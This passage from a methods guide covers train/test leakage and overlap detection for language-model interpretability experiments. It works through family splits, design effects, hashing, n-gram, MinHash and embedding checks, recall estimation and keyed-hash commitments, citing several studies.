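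The data contain 12,010 enzymes but only 1,354 molecules, so most molecules would appear on both sides of any split by enzyme. Separating both factors also left fewer data. To check whether this explained the decline, Atabaigi Elmi and colleagues split the reduced data in the original way. FusionESP scored 0.944, so the loss of data explains very little of the decline. These models learned from the shared molecules, whereas a screen only chooses components, so the size of the decline is weak evidence about attention heads. But the study shows that the factor researchers think of first may not be the one that matters.

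### Pair leakage

Related items usually inflate a result, but they can also lower it. Yen (2026), in *Decomposition-Induced Context-Memory Conflict*, trained linear probes on Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct to detect when a text contradicts what the model learned in training. The training data came from NQ-Swap, a set of questions paired with texts in which another answer of the same type replaces the right one. NQ-Swap stores each example as two rows, one with a conflict and one without.

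A random split by row often put one row of an example in the training data and the other in the test data. With this split, the probe at layer 8 had a held-out accuracy of 0.244, far worse than guessing. When Yen split by example, which kept both rows together, the accuracy was 0.56.

The score fell because the two rows of an example are nearly identical but have opposite labels. A probe with thousands of weights and only a few hundred training rows can fit those rows almost individually. When it receives the near-copy of a training row, it tends to give the label it learned for the original, which is always wrong for the copy. If 80% of the rows are in the training data and the probe always makes this mistake, it will be wrong on the 80% of test rows whose partners it has seen and right on about half of the others, for an accuracy of about 10%. At later layers, the two rows' activations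 may differ enough for the probe to tell them apart.

Using held-out accuracy with the split by row, Yen had chosen layer 20. Yen then applied the probes to a different task, in which the model had broken a biography with an altered year into separate claims. The probes had to distinguish claims in which the model restored the true year from claims in which it copied the altered one. The layer 20 probe had an AUC of 0.63, well within the range of random directions, while the layer 28 probe had an AUC of 0.98. Yen concludes that accuracy under a leaky split is unusable for choosing a layer.

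A correct split would not have led Yen to choose layer 28 either. Over 20 splits by example, held-out accuracy averaged 0.88 at layer 20 and 0.82 at layer 28. The leak made the comparison between layers invalid, but there is no evidence in Yen's figures that it changed which layer scored higher. The larger problem was that accuracy on NQ-Swap did not predict performance on the new task.

A similar leak could affect the running example. Suppose a head favours whichever name comes first in the prompt. Ablating it lowers the logit difference when the right answer is the first name and raises it when the right answer is the second. If the team puts "Alice and Bob" in one set and "Bob and Alice" in the other, a head whose estimated effect was too high in the screen because of name order will tend to have one that is too low in the confirmation. The team may then discard a head that matters. A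 low confirmation estimate is therefore no evidence that the two sets were separate.

### Fresh seeds and fresh items

When a model generates text by random sampling, researchers can also repeat a test on the same items with new random seeds. İşcan (2026) did this in *Falsification, Not Exposure*, a study of how small language models repair faulty programs. The study covered 290 pairs of a model and a programming task where eight earlier attempts had all failed. İşcan compared several ways of prompting for another attempt, including showing the model its failed program, showing it the program and the tests it had failed, and giving it the task again from scratch.

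In an exploratory run, 28 combinations were solved only when starting from scratch and 10 only when the failed program was shown, a net effect of +18 for starting from scratch. Adding the failed tests to the failed program also had a net effect of +18 over showing the program alone. İşcan had not planned either comparison, so he wrote down a new analysis in advance and repeated both on the same 290 combinations with new seeds. The counts changed to 25 against 7 and 21 against 3, but both net effects were again +18.

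This repetition tests whether the result depended on the particular programs the models generated, not whether it holds for other tasks, which İşcan explicitly does not claim. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* divides the variance of a score into a part that comes from which questions were drawn and a part that comes from random sampling of the answers. If the chance of a right answer is spread evenly between 0 and 1 across questions, these parts are 1/12 and 1/6. New seeds redraw only the second part, so a method chosen for its high score would keep about a third of its selection bias in the repetition. In the running example, which involves no random sampling, new seeds would remove none of the bias.

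İşcan also tried 60 combinations that were not among the 290. Both net effects shrank to +1. A third comparison, between the failed tests and generic filler text of the same shape, favoured the tests by 15 among the 290 but the filler by 2 among the 60. Part of the drop reflects the smaller number of combinations, since an effect of +18 in 290 corresponds to only about +4 in 60. The two results of +1 also rested on three and five combinations in which the methods differed. The make-up of the sets differed too, as one of the three models accounted for 45 of the 60 combinations but only 119 of the 290. The smaller set therefore neither confirms nor refutes the effect on other tasks, and İşcan treats it only as a check on sensitivity.

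### How many independent items there are

Families also affect the precision of the confirmation, even when no family appears in both sets. Treating repeated measurements of one unit as if they came from independent units is called pseudoreplication. *The problem of pseudoreplication in neuroscientific studies* (Lazic, 2010) illustrates it with two simulated rats, each measured ten times, from a population whose true average is 50. An analysis that treats all 20 measurements as independent gives a 95% interval of 32.9 to 40.2, which excludes the true average. Averaging each rat's measurements first leaves two values, which give an interval of −46.3 to 119.4. More measurements of the same two rats would narrow the first interval without providing any information about other rats.

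The loss of precision depends on how similar the members of a family are. Let $\gamma$ be the intraclass correlation, which is the share of the total variance that lies between families (the 5% in the template example). If $n$ items come in families of $m$, the design effect and the effective sample size are

$$D = 1+(m-1)\gamma, \qquad n_{\text{eff}}=\frac{n}{D}.$$

When $\gamma$ is 0, every item counts in full, and when it is 1, each family counts as one item. The table shows what happens to the 256 confirmation prompts when $\gamma$ is 0.05, ignoring any effect of shared names.

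| Templates | Prompts per template | Design effect | Effective sample size | Standard error (logits) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 64 | 4.15 | 62 | 0.127 |
| 8 | 32 | 2.55 | 100 | 0.100 |
| 32 | 8 | 1.35 | 190 | 0.073 |
| 256 | 1 | 1 | 256 | 0.0625 |

With four templates, the standard error is twice what the simple formula gives. The team needs more templates. Generating more prompts from the same four barely helps, because the effective sample size cannot exceed 80, the number of templates divided by $\gamma$.

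Real correlations can be much higher than 0.05. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* compares naive standard errors with clustered ones, which allow for correlation within families. For MGSM, a test of 250 mathematics questions, each in ten languages, the clustered standard error was 1.88 times the naive one, so the 2,500 items gave only as much precision as about 700 independent ones. The ratio was 3.05 for DROP, which asks many questions about each passage, but only 1.10 for RACE-H, another reading test. İşcan's 290 combinations came from 202 tasks, since a task could appear with more than one model, but resampling whole tasks hardly changed the intervals. Researchers therefore need to estimate the correlation in their own data.

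Clustered standard errors become unreliable when there are few families. *GYROval* (2026), a benchmark of cultural values in language models, cites a conventional minimum of about 50 clusters and says that with 11 to 20 clusters, a test at the nominal 5% level gives false positives 8 to 12% of the time. *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (2025) tested several kinds of interval on simulated questions grouped in clusters. The only interval that contained the true value as often as it should at every sample size came from a Bayesian model that explicitly represented the clusters.

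A simple alternative is to average a head's effect within each of the four templates and treat the four averages as the data. A 95% interval from four values extends 3.18 standard errors (about 0.41 logits) to either side, instead of 1.96 standard errors. The naive interval extends only 0.12 logits. A head with a true effect of 0.3 logits would look clearly different from zero under the naive analysis, but four templates would usually be too few to distinguish it from zero.

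The correction also depends on the population. *GYROval* cites work by Abadie and colleagues showing that the need for clustering depends on how researchers sampled the units, and that correlation within families is not enough to require it. If the team makes a claim about only its four templates, it has sampled all of them, so the differences between them add no uncertainty about other templates.

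### What strict separation costs

Discarding three quarters of the possible prompts matters little to a team that generates its prompts, because 3,968 are left for a confirmation that needs 256. The main drawback is that each side has fewer templates. In the example with $\gamma$ at 0.05, confirming on all eight templates gives a standard error of 0.10 logits and a bias of 0.14 for the best null head. Confirming on four new templates removes the bias but raises the standard error to 0.127. The strict split is clearly better for a claim about templates in general, though the estimate is imprecise. If the team writes 24 more templates and puts 16 in each set, the standard error falls to 0.083, which is well worth perhaps an afternoon's work.

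Teams that work with existing documents or recordings cannot easily make more of them. Meiklejohn notes that he cannot use the shows he holds back to find out why his system fails. Such a team may have to share a factor between the sets. If so, it should choose a factor that it has reason to think has little influence, and limit its claim to the values it tested. For instance, sharing 64 common first names between the sets may be acceptable where sharing four templates would not be.

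Strict separation can also change the population of prompts. Wu and colleagues found that different templates tend to activate different circuits, so a head may have a smaller effect in the confirmation because the new templates depend on it less. Assigning templates at random prevents systematic differences, such as putting all the natural-sounding ones in one set, but with four per set, a large difference could still arise by chance. To check whether the templates explain a smaller effect, the team can also test the chosen heads on new names in the old templates. If a head's effect is large there but close to zero in the new templates, the head probably matters in the old templates and not more widely. If the effect is small in both, that suggests the screen overestimated the head because of the particular prompts it used.

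The strictest split is too strict for some purposes. Atabaigi Elmi and colleagues point out that researchers looking for new uses of existing drugs may be working with molecules from the same pool as the training data. Park and Marcotte, whose work *SPRINT* describes, measured how often the proteins in human protein pairs had appeared in the training data. In a large database of interactions, both proteins had appeared for 19.2% of pairs, only one for 49.2%, and neither for 31.6%. Earlier tests had used almost only pairs in which both had appeared, so they overstated how well the methods would do on the rest. A test that used only pairs in which neither had appeared would cover less than a third of the population and would probably understate performance on the remainder. Researchers who expect a mixture in practice can report a separate result for each kind of pair and weight the results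 by how often each kind occurs.

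## Checking the two sets for overlap

A split by families separates only the items that the team knows to be related. Two people may have written nearly the same template, or a public data set may list one question under two identifiers, and the build records would not show it. So after the split, and before measuring any effect on the confirmation items, the team should compare the two sets directly. With 64 screening items and 256 confirmation items, there are only 16,384 pairs, so even slow methods are practical. It still makes sense to run the fastest methods first and remove the overlapping items they find.

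### Build records

The easiest check compares identifiers and generator settings. In the running example, each prompt has a record with its template and its two names, and a short script can list every template, name or combination that occurs in both sets. This finds links that comparing the wording would miss, such as two very different questions about the same article. But it misses any link the records leave out. For example, it treats "Sara" and "Sarah" as different names, and a template about a store as different from the same template about a shop.

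Some sharing is deliberate, and an audit should count it separately. *Multi-Step Tool-Calling over Korean Open Public APIs* (2026) describes 145 test tasks and 1,781 training tasks that use the same pool of online services. On average, the training tasks cover 62.9% of the functions that a test task needs, which is intended. None of the 145 test requests appears word for word in the training data, and the paper calls this the strongest available evidence against contamination. That seems too generous, because two requests written separately for the same function would rarely match word for word. One would expect a count of zero even if many test requests closely resembled training requests.

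### Hashes of normalised text

A hash function turns a text of any length into a short code. The same text always gives the same code, and two different texts practically never share one. The team first normalises each prompt, for instance by converting it to lower case and removing punctuation and extra spaces, then hashes it and looks for codes that occur in both sets. This finds every prompt that appears in both sets with the same wording, but it misses reworded copies because changing even one word changes the code. The team can also publish the codes as evidence for outsiders.

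How much overlap a hash check finds depends on what the normalisation removes. *StepGame* (Shi, Zhang and Lipani, 2022) examined two tasks from bAbI, a collection of 20 synthetic question-answering tasks. In task 17, on the relative positions of objects, 23.2% of the test items also appeared in the training set. In task 19, on finding a path between places, 80.2% did once each story was reduced to the sentences needed for the answer. A hash of the full stories would have missed copies that differed only in irrelevant sentences.

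The overlap arose because every story used the same four names and only four spatial relations, which left the generator few possible items. Shi and colleagues built their own data set, StepGame, with 26 names and eight relations. They calculated that, before any templates are applied, this allows 10,400 possible items when the answer takes one step of reasoning and more than 23 million when it takes two. They measured a 1.09% overlap between training and test items, which fell to zero when they left out the one-step items.

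Hashing works for numerical data too. In *Fifty-Two Shades of Pig*, Swelam, Küken and colleagues (2026) audited the UCR archive, a standard collection of 128 data sets for classifying time series such as heart traces and power consumption. They gave all missing values the same code, so that identical padding would match, and then hashed each series as a string of bytes. In 17 of the 128 data sets, at least one test series was an exact copy of a training series. In one of these, PowerCons, 67 of the 180 test series were exact copies.

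Copies shared between the training and test data can change accuracy a lot. On the Crop data set, a classifier was right on 99.2% of the copied test series and 72.2% of the others. On PowerCons the figures were 100% and 99.1%, so copies could hardly have inflated accuracy. This comparison can mislead if the copied series are also easier to classify, so Swelam and colleagues also removed the duplicates from the training data and retrained. Accuracy fell on several data sets. In one case, accuracy was lower on the copied series (36.5%) than on the rest (75.2%) because some copies had conflicting labels.

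Hashing alone would have found only 17 of the 41 known problems in the audit. In the other 24 data sets, Swelam and colleagues found no exact copy but did find a shared source, such as five people whose hand movements appeared on both sides of the split. They learned this from the documentation and the structure of the data. For another 65 data sets, the documentation was too thin to tell.

### Shared word sequences

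To find partial copies, the team can look for runs of *n* consecutive words, called n-grams, that occur in both sets. Developers of language models use this method to keep test questions out of their training data. *K2-Horizon* (2026) describes a recent version, which looks for matching runs of eight words and then scores the overlap. Rare runs count for more than common ones, and short items have to match more closely than long ones. According to the same report, the search will not find paraphrased or translated items.

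Short prompts need a smaller *n*. The GPT-3 developers treated a shared run of 13 words as contamination, but the earlier prompt "When Alice and Bob went to the store, Alice gave a book to" is 13 words long, so that rule would find only exact copies of it.

Suppose the team uses runs of two words instead. It compares the prompt, call it A, with two others:

- B: "When Carol and David went to the store, Carol gave a book to"
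- C: "Alice and Bob visited the shop together, where Alice handed a novel to"

Each prompt contains 12 different two-word runs. A and B share six of them ("went to", "to the", "the store", "gave a", "a book" and "book to"). The usual measure is Jaccard similarity, the number of runs the two texts share divided by the number that appear in at least one of them. For A and B it is 6/18, or 0.33. A and C share only "Alice and" and "and Bob", which gives 2/22, or 0.09.

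If the team wants to find reworded prompts, the comparison ranks these pairs in the wrong order, because C has the same names, event and answer as A, while B only comes from the same template. The match between A and B is a failure of the split only if the team's claim extends to new templates.

In *Rethinking Benchmark and Contamination for Language Models with Rephrased Samples*, Yang, Chiang and colleagues (2023) describe two different multiple-choice questions about group theory that had the same four options ("True, True", "False, False" and so on), which were enough to produce a match. The weighting in *K2-Horizon* should reduce such false matches, because a phrase that appears in every item counts for little. A team with its own templates can also delete the template text before comparing, which leaves only the names and other inserted words.

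### MinHash

Comparing every pair becomes impractical with large collections. In *CS246*, a Stanford course on mining large data sets, Leskovec (2025) calculates that a million documents form about 5 × 10¹¹ pairs, which would take five days to compare at a million comparisons per second. MinHash avoids most of that work by replacing each text with a short list of numbers, called a signature, that preserves Jaccard similarity.

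Prompts A and B contain 18 different two-word runs between them, six of which appear in both. Suppose these 18 runs are shuffled into a random order, and each prompt is given the position of the earliest run it contains. The two positions match only if the first run in the order is one of the six shared runs, since otherwise only one prompt contains it. The chance of a match is therefore 6/18, which is the prompts' Jaccard similarity. Repeating this with 100 different orders gives each prompt a signature of 100 numbers, and the share of positions in which two signatures agree estimates the similarity. In practice, hash functions replace the shuffled orders.

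The saving comes from a second step, called locality-sensitive hashing. The program cuts each signature into bands, for example 20 bands of five numbers, and compares two texts only if all five numbers agree in at least one band. For a pair with similarity *s*, the chance that a given band agrees is $s^5$, so

$$P(\text{flagged}) = 1-(1-s^5)^{20}.$$

The table compares this with ten bands of ten numbers, which use a signature of the same length.

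| Jaccard similarity | 20 bands of 5 | 10 bands of 10 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 0.047 | 0.0001 |
| 0.5 | 0.470 | 0.010 |
| 0.8 | 0.9996 | 0.68 |

With 20 bands, the method almost never misses a pair with a similarity of 0.8, but it flags about one in 20 pairs with a similarity of 0.3. Using ten longer bands nearly eliminates those false alarms but misses a third of the pairs at 0.8. In either case, Leskovec recommends comparing the flagged pairs directly, which removes the false alarms but can't recover the missed pairs.

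With 20 bands, the chance that MinHash flags A and B as a pair is about 8%, and the chance that it flags A and its paraphrase C is about 1 in 8,000. MinHash can only approximate the Jaccard similarity, so its results have the same errors. A team with 16,384 pairs has no reason to use it, because computing every similarity exactly takes seconds. MinHash is useful when the team draws its items from a large corpus and has to compare the whole pool.

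### Embedding similarity

Finding paraphrases requires comparing meanings. An embedding model converts each text into a vector, and texts with similar meanings should get vectors that point in similar directions. The usual measure of similarity is the cosine of the angle between two vectors, which is 1 when they point in the same direction. The team computes 320 vectors and lists the most similar screening items for each confirmation item.

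Yang and colleagues tested this and other methods on questions from three subjects of MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam. For each subject and type of copy, they used 100 pairs of a question and its copy and 100 random pairs. The scores below are F1 scores, which combine the share of true copies that a method flags with the share of its flags that are correct. A perfect method scores 1 and random guessing scores 0.5. Each range covers the three subjects.

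| Method | Exact copies | Reworded in English | Translated into Chinese |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shared run of 10 words | 0.816–1 | 0 | 0 |
| Embeddings, Multi-QA model | 0.980–0.995 | 0.805–0.985 | 0–0.179 |
| Embeddings, multilingual model | 0.939–1 | 0.111–0.985 | 0.939–1 |
| Embeddings, then a language model as judge | 1 | 0.940–0.970 | 0.950–0.990 |

The zeros for shared words are partly due to the test's design. Yang and colleagues discarded any reworded question that a detector such as an n-gram search could still recognise, and generated another. The random pairs were also an easy test for false alarms, since a team's unrelated prompts may come from the same few templates and so share wording.

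Embeddings find most paraphrases, but only with a suitable cutoff, and Yang and colleagues found that no single cutoff suited all subjects. At 0.8, the method could tell copies from other questions in abstract algebra but would miss reworded questions in sociology. At 0.4, it would produce many false alarms in algebra, where even unrelated questions resemble each other. The similarity scale also depends on the embedding model, so a team can't take its cutoff from another study.

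*StepGuard* (2026), which trains a model to monitor the steps of AI agents, reports each test instruction's highest similarity to any training instruction. On every benchmark, at least 99.7% of these values were below 0.90, and the 99th percentile was no higher than 0.885. Reporting the distribution is better than reporting only that no duplicates were found, but the figures are hard to interpret without knowing how paraphrases score with the same embedding model. If a typical paraphrase scores 0.85, nearly all paraphrases would fall below 0.90. *StepGuard* also reports the average similarity between each training example and its nearest neighbour within the training set. This is a useful baseline because most items in a set built from templates will have a close neighbour. In the running example, the team could check whether the confirmation prompts are less similar to the screening prompts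 than the screening prompts are to each other, as they should be after a split by family.

Checking only the nearest neighbour can also miss overlap. Spiesberger, Vazquez and colleagues (2026), in *Soft Contamination Means Benchmarks Test Shallow Generalization*, searched an open model's training data for tasks equivalent to those in two programming tests. For CodeForces, a set of competition problems, the most similar training text was equivalent for only 28.4% of problems. When they examined the 100 most similar texts from each training data set, they found an equivalent for 75.9%.

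### Judging candidate pairs

A pair with high similarity is only a candidate for overlap. In the samples that Spiesberger and colleagues examined, between 60 and 85% of pairs with a cosine above 0.8 were true equivalents, so a person or a language model has to read the pairs. Reading all 16,384 pairs at five seconds each would take a person about 23 hours, but reading only the five nearest screening items for each of the 256 confirmation items would take less than two.

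A reader can recognise items that are related only by meaning. Yang and colleagues used a language model as a judge and found 79 test problems in MATH, a set of competition mathematics problems, that had a reworded version in its training set. For example, the test problem "How many three-digit positive integers are multiples of 11?" matches a training problem about how many positive 3-digit numbers are divisible by 11.

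Judges make errors too. Spiesberger and colleagues labelled 190 pairs by hand and compared their judge with those labels. It recognised at least 96% of the exact and equivalent pairs and wrongly flagged at most 5.5% of the unrelated ones. It did worse on pairs in which one task contained the other, missing 30.4% of them for CodeForces and 16.5% for MBPP, a set of basic Python exercises. With a false-alarm rate of 5.5%, judging the 1,280 nearest pairs in the running example would produce about 70 false alarms, which a person can check in a few minutes.

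Spiesberger and colleagues then ran the standard methods on the equivalent pairs they had found. No single method removed more than 6.5% of them. A search for shared runs of 13 words removed 6.09% for CodeForces and 0.10% for MBPP. Combining MinHash at a similarity of 0.8 with a 13-word match removed 0.09% for CodeForces and none for MBPP. These pairs occurred naturally, unlike the reworded questions of 2023, which were designed to defeat the n-gram search. But the definition of equivalence was broad enough to include a training task that was more general than the test task, which few people would call a copy. The researchers had also found the pairs through embeddings, so their figures do not show how many pairs an embedding search misses.

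The judge needs a definition of a match, and the right one isn't always obvious. Yang and colleagues describe two arithmetic problems, one about Emil's age and the other about Diane's, that have the same structure but different names and numbers. They leave open whether this counts as contamination. For a study of attention heads, the answer depends on $\rho$, the correlation between a head's deviations on an item and on its near-copy. The team can estimate $\rho$ without using the confirmation set by rewording the 64 screening items, measuring the heads on both versions, and correlating the results. If $\rho$ is close to zero for prompts that differ only in their names, the team can tell the judge to ignore such pairs.

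### Identical activations

Two items with different text can still be identical at the position the study measures. In the usual kind of language model, the activations at a word depend only on the text up to and including that word. "When Alice and Bob went to the store" and "When Alice and Bob went to the park" therefore produce the same activations at "went". A team that trains a probe on activations at that position would use the same data point twice, even though the prompts have different hashes.

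*Linear Separability of Activation Representations after Supervised Fine-Tuning on Incorrect Responses* (Zolfaghari, 2026) reports duplicates of this kind. Zolfaghari fine-tuned one version of each of five language models on correct answers and another on incorrect answers, then trained probes on their activations to tell the two versions apart. As a control, Zolfaghari fine-tuned two copies of each model on random data unrelated to honesty. The probes distinguished these copies almost perfectly too, which looked suspicious.

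The cause seemed to be that the study averaged each response's activations over all tokens, which could give short or templated responses identical or nearly identical vectors. Ordinary cross-validation then put some copies in the training set and others in the test set, so the probe could classify test vectors using copies it had been trained on. Zolfaghari checked the vectors pair by pair for bitwise equality, found which sets the duplicates were in, and changed the cross-validation to keep all copies of a vector together.

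After the correction, the probes still had an AUC of about 0.99 to 1.00 in the control, so the leak was not the reason for the high score. Zolfaghari concludes that fine-tuning leaves a strong trace in the activations whatever the data are about. The study doesn't report how many vectors were duplicates, which makes it hard to judge how much the leak could have affected the score.

The check takes little extra work if the team already stores activations. Running the same text in a different batch can change the last digits of its activations, so the team should search for both exact matches and vectors that differ only by rounding. The team should run the confirmation items through the intact model only, since ablating a head on them at this stage would reveal the results.

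The similarity of two items' activations or wording does not reliably show whether their results are related. When Zolfaghari tested the probes on reworded versions of the questions, the probes' AUC fell from above 0.999 to between 0.52 and 0.59, barely better than chance. Zolfaghari cautions that the models in this test may have had different fine-tuning settings from those in the main experiment. The result also concerns probes rather than ablation. Still, it is a reason to measure $\rho$ instead of assuming that a paraphrase behaves like a copy.

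### Measuring what a check misses

A check may find no overlap because there is none or because it misses the overlap that exists. To distinguish these possibilities, the team can have someone reword, say, 50 screening items and mix them into a trial copy of the confirmation file. The team then runs the complete check, including the search for candidates and the judge, and calculates its recall as the share of the 50 items it finds.

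Recall differs between types of copy (see the table of F1 scores), so the team should plant each type that could plausibly occur: exact copies, changed names, paraphrases and, in a multilingual study, translations. Whoever judges the pairs should not know which ones are planted. Preferably, a different person or model should write the paraphrases, since a language model may be unusually good at recognising its own rewordings. The trial file should also contain unrelated prompts from the same template to show how many false alarms to expect.

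Choosing the cutoff can inflate recall, just as choosing heads inflates their effects, so the team should choose the cutoff with half of the planted items and measure recall with the other half. The team then has to delete the trial file, or the planted copies will end up in the real confirmation set.

Suppose the check finds 40 of 50 planted paraphrases that were not used to set the cutoff. The estimated recall is 0.8, but with only 50 items the true recall could be lower. The one-sided 95% lower confidence limit is about 0.68.

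Planted pairs can represent only the relations that someone has thought of. *Benchleaking Is Accelerating* (2026) mentions WinoGrande, a test built from twin sentences that differ in one word and have opposite answers. Matches between twins are no evidence that a model has seen the test, because the sentences are alike by construction. But if one twin were in the screening set and the other in the confirmation set, they would be the sort of pair that made Yen's probe score worse than guessing. A judge told to look for questions with the same answer would miss them.

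### How much overlap could remain

Once the team knows the recall, it can put a limit on the overlap that might remain. Suppose it draws 200 confirmation items at random from a large pool, checks each against all the screening items, and finds no match. If a share $f$ of the pool is related to the screening set and the check finds related items with probability $r$, the chance of finding nothing is $(1-rf)^{200}$. The largest $f$ for which this chance is still 5% is

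$$f_{\max}=\frac{1-0.05^{1/200}}{r}\approx\frac{0.015}{r}.$$

With perfect recall, the team can therefore say with 95% confidence that at most about 1.5% of the items overlap. Even if every related item is an exact copy, the earlier formula $f\rho b$, with $b$ at 0.40 logits, gives a bias of about 0.006 logits, or about a tenth of the standard error. This bias raises the chance that a useless head passes the test from 5% to about 6%.

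| Recall of the check | Largest overlap | Largest bias (logits), for $\rho=1$ |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.5% | 0.006 |
| 0.8 | 1.9% | 0.007 |
| 0.5 | 3.0% | 0.012 |
| 0.06 | 25% | 0.10 |

The last row uses roughly the recall that Spiesberger and colleagues found for runs of 13 words on CodeForces. Recall on short prompts might be quite different, but with recall this low, a check that finds no overlap would still be compatible with an overlap of 25%, as large as if the team had left all 64 screening items in the confirmation set. The true bias would probably be smaller, since the relatives that a word search misses are mostly reworded and their $\rho$ should be below 1.

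The recall is also an estimate. At its lower limit of 0.68, the overlap is at most 2.2% and the bias is at most 0.009 logits. These bounds combine two limits that each hold with 95% confidence, so the team can claim only 90% confidence in them.

If the 200 items come from the 256 that the team will use, the limit is tighter, because only 56 items remain unchecked. With two related items among the 256, the chance that both are among those 56 is 4.7%. A team with perfect recall that finds no related items in the 200 can rule out more than one in the full set at 95% confidence, which limits the bias to less than 0.002 logits. The team might as well check the remaining 56 too, so that it can miss overlap only through imperfect recall. Sampling makes more sense for confirmation sets with thousands of items.

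When a check finds matches, its recall can be used to estimate how many it missed. If a check with a recall of 0.8 finds eight related items, there were probably about ten, so about two are probably still in the set. The team should find out how the eight got in, since the others may have got in the same way. It should then replace every related item it has found with a new one from an unrelated family and run the check again. The team must do all this before anyone measures a head on the confirmation items, because once it knows the effects, it could easily find reasons to call an inconvenient item a duplicate.

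## Giving others evidence that the sets are disjoint

When a team splits its items by family and checks the two sets for overlap, readers have only its word that it did so. A paper that describes its confirmation items as "held out" usually makes three claims, and each needs different evidence.

| Claim | Evidence | What remains open |
|---|---|---|
| The two published lists share no entry | The lists themselves | Reworded copies, and whether the team used these lists |
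| The team ran the listed items | Logs that identify each item, and a rerun | Runs that the logs leave out |
| Nobody used the confirmation items earlier | Access records, or items that did not exist earlier | Any use that left no record |

Anyone who has both lists can check them for shared entries in seconds. Checking that the team ran the listed items is unusually easy in research on model internals, because a rerun reproduces the original result almost exactly. If the team reports that ablating a head lowered the logit difference by 0.31 on a certain prompt, a verifier with the same weights can repeat the ablation on that prompt and compare the results.

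It is harder to show that the confirmation items were not used earlier, because the claim is that something never happened. A researcher might have run them on a laptop months ago and deleted the output, and the team's files would look the same as if the run had never taken place. *The Limits of AI Data Transparency Policy* (Shen, Liu and colleagues, 2026) describes the same difficulty with disclosures of training data. There are ways to test whether a developer used the data it disclosed, but it is very difficult to verify that the disclosure is complete without knowing which other data to test for.

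Files can still show that the claim is false. In *What You Can't See Is Still What You Learn*, Marincat (2026) trained sixty small systems, each consisting of four calls to a language model, to test whether limiting what each call can read helps the system combine familiar arithmetic operations. The plan forbade evaluating any system on the main test items until all sixty had finished training, but the saved file times showed that the software had evaluated 59 of them before the last one finished. Marincat reports no change to the design in response to these early results, but acknowledges that the plan no longer protected against their influence.

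### A record that others can check

The procedure relies on a commitment, which is a published digest that fixes the content of a file without revealing it. The team in the running example makes one commitment before the screen, to fix the items. It makes another at the freeze, when it has chosen its eight heads but has not yet seen any confirmation results, to fix the heads, the measure and the pass rule. The steps are:

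1. Normalise every item in both sets with the same script, and keep the script.
2. Draw a random 32-byte key and use it to compute a keyed hash of each item and of each family label, such as its template and its names. A keyed hash mixes a secret key into the computation, so that only someone with the key can work out the code for a given text. HMAC-SHA256 is a standard choice.
3. Sort each list of codes. Sorting removes any information in the original order and makes the same set of items always produce the same file.
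4. Hash the sorted lists, the script and the key together, and publish the digest through a service that records the date independently. Do this before measuring any head.
5. In both stages, have the software write a hash of the exact prompt next to every result.
6. After the confirmation, publish the key, the items and the logs.
7. Let a verifier recompute the codes and the digest, look for codes that occur in both lists, match the logs to the items, and rerun a sample of the results.

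The team needs one set of hashes for comparing items and another for the logs, because normalising the text removes differences that remain in the model's input. *MedPhysBench* (Nusrat, 2026) deals with a similar problem in a test of medical physics calculations. Software generates the test's 1,200 secret items by filling templates with numbers. Nusrat published a digest of the sorted item identifiers and of hashes of the numbers. This digest did not cover the wording, so Nusrat also published hashes of the software packages that contain the templates and the grader.

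The record should also fix the number of items in each set. *Sealed bets on emerging research topics* (2026), which commits in advance to lists of research topics expected to grow, allows exactly twenty topics per list, because a method would prove nothing if it could keep adding topics until one succeeded. The same problem would arise if a team could keep adding confirmation items until a head passed.

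In the running example, the confirmation took only 2,048 ablated runs, so a verifier can repeat all of it. The verifier could also recompute the screen's averages for the eight chosen heads and twelve others on all 64 items, which takes 1,280 runs. If these match the published averages, the team did not include any other items in them, but it may still have run another screen that it never mentioned.

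### Dates

For others to check when a plan or set of files was fixed, someone outside the team has to record the date. Xu and Chen (2026), in *What Does a Harness Repair?*, ran four preregistered studies of software that searches for better prompts and settings around a fixed language model. They froze the plan for the first study in their own private repository, and they acknowledge that nobody else can check when they did so. They registered the fourth on the Open Science Framework, a public registry. Marincat deposited 38 hashed files in Software Heritage, an independent archive of source code, which stored them before Marincat drew the random seed for the test.

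A timestamp shows only that the item lists existed by a certain date. If a registry received them on Monday, the team may still have finished its screen on Sunday. To show that one step came after another, the team has to make the later step depend on something that nobody could have known at the time of the earlier one.

### Why the hash needs a key

Without a key, anyone can hash a guess and compare the result with the published codes. The running example has only 32,256 possible prompts, and an ordinary computer can hash all of them in well under a second. Someone who knew or guessed the templates and names could therefore recover the entire confirmation set from its unkeyed codes. With a secret 32-byte key, the guesser would have to find the key first, and there are too many possible keys to try.

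Xu and Chen discovered this problem when they accidentally uploaded three lists of hashes along with some prompts they wanted an AI assistant to review. Some of the hashes came from requests that contained the right answer, because the study deliberately tested what happens when answers leak into the prompt. Anyone who knew the rest of such a request could try each possible answer until the hash matched. The assistant had both the hash and the rest of the request for seven held-out rows. Xu and Chen excluded those rows from every analysis, whether or not anyone had tried to recover the answers.

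A single digest of a whole list is much safer than one code per item, since a guesser would have to get every item right at once. But if a generator builds the items from a seed between 0 and 9,999, the guesser can find the seed, and with it every item, in at most 10,000 attempts. Nusrat therefore derived the seeds for the test items from a secret 32-byte key.

### Hiding and binding

According to *Certified in Theory, Broken in Practice* (2026), a commitment must be hiding, which means that it leaks nothing about the content, and binding, which means that nobody can feasibly open it to two different contents. An unkeyed hash of a short prompt is binding but not hiding, while a promise to reveal the items later, with nothing published now, is only hiding.

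If the team uses one secret key to compute the codes for both sets, identical items get identical codes, so readers can check the lists for overlap even before the team publishes the key. Until then, however, they can't confirm that the team used the same key for both sets. The team also can't prove which item a code stands for without revealing the key, which would let readers test guesses about all the other items.

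Karamuk, Glinka and Wolff (2026), in *Verifiable Random Sampling of Private Data Without a Trusted Single Party*, instead give every item its own random value, called a salt. For an item with hash $h_i$ and salt $s_i$, the published code is

$$c_i = \text{SHA-256}(\text{tag}\,\|\,s_i\,\|\,h_i),$$

where the bars mean joining the pieces end to end and the tag is a fixed label for this kind of code. The holder can open one item by revealing its salt, and the others stay hidden. But two copies of the same prompt now have different codes, so two lists of salted codes would share no entry even if the two sets were identical. A team must not offer such lists as evidence of separation.

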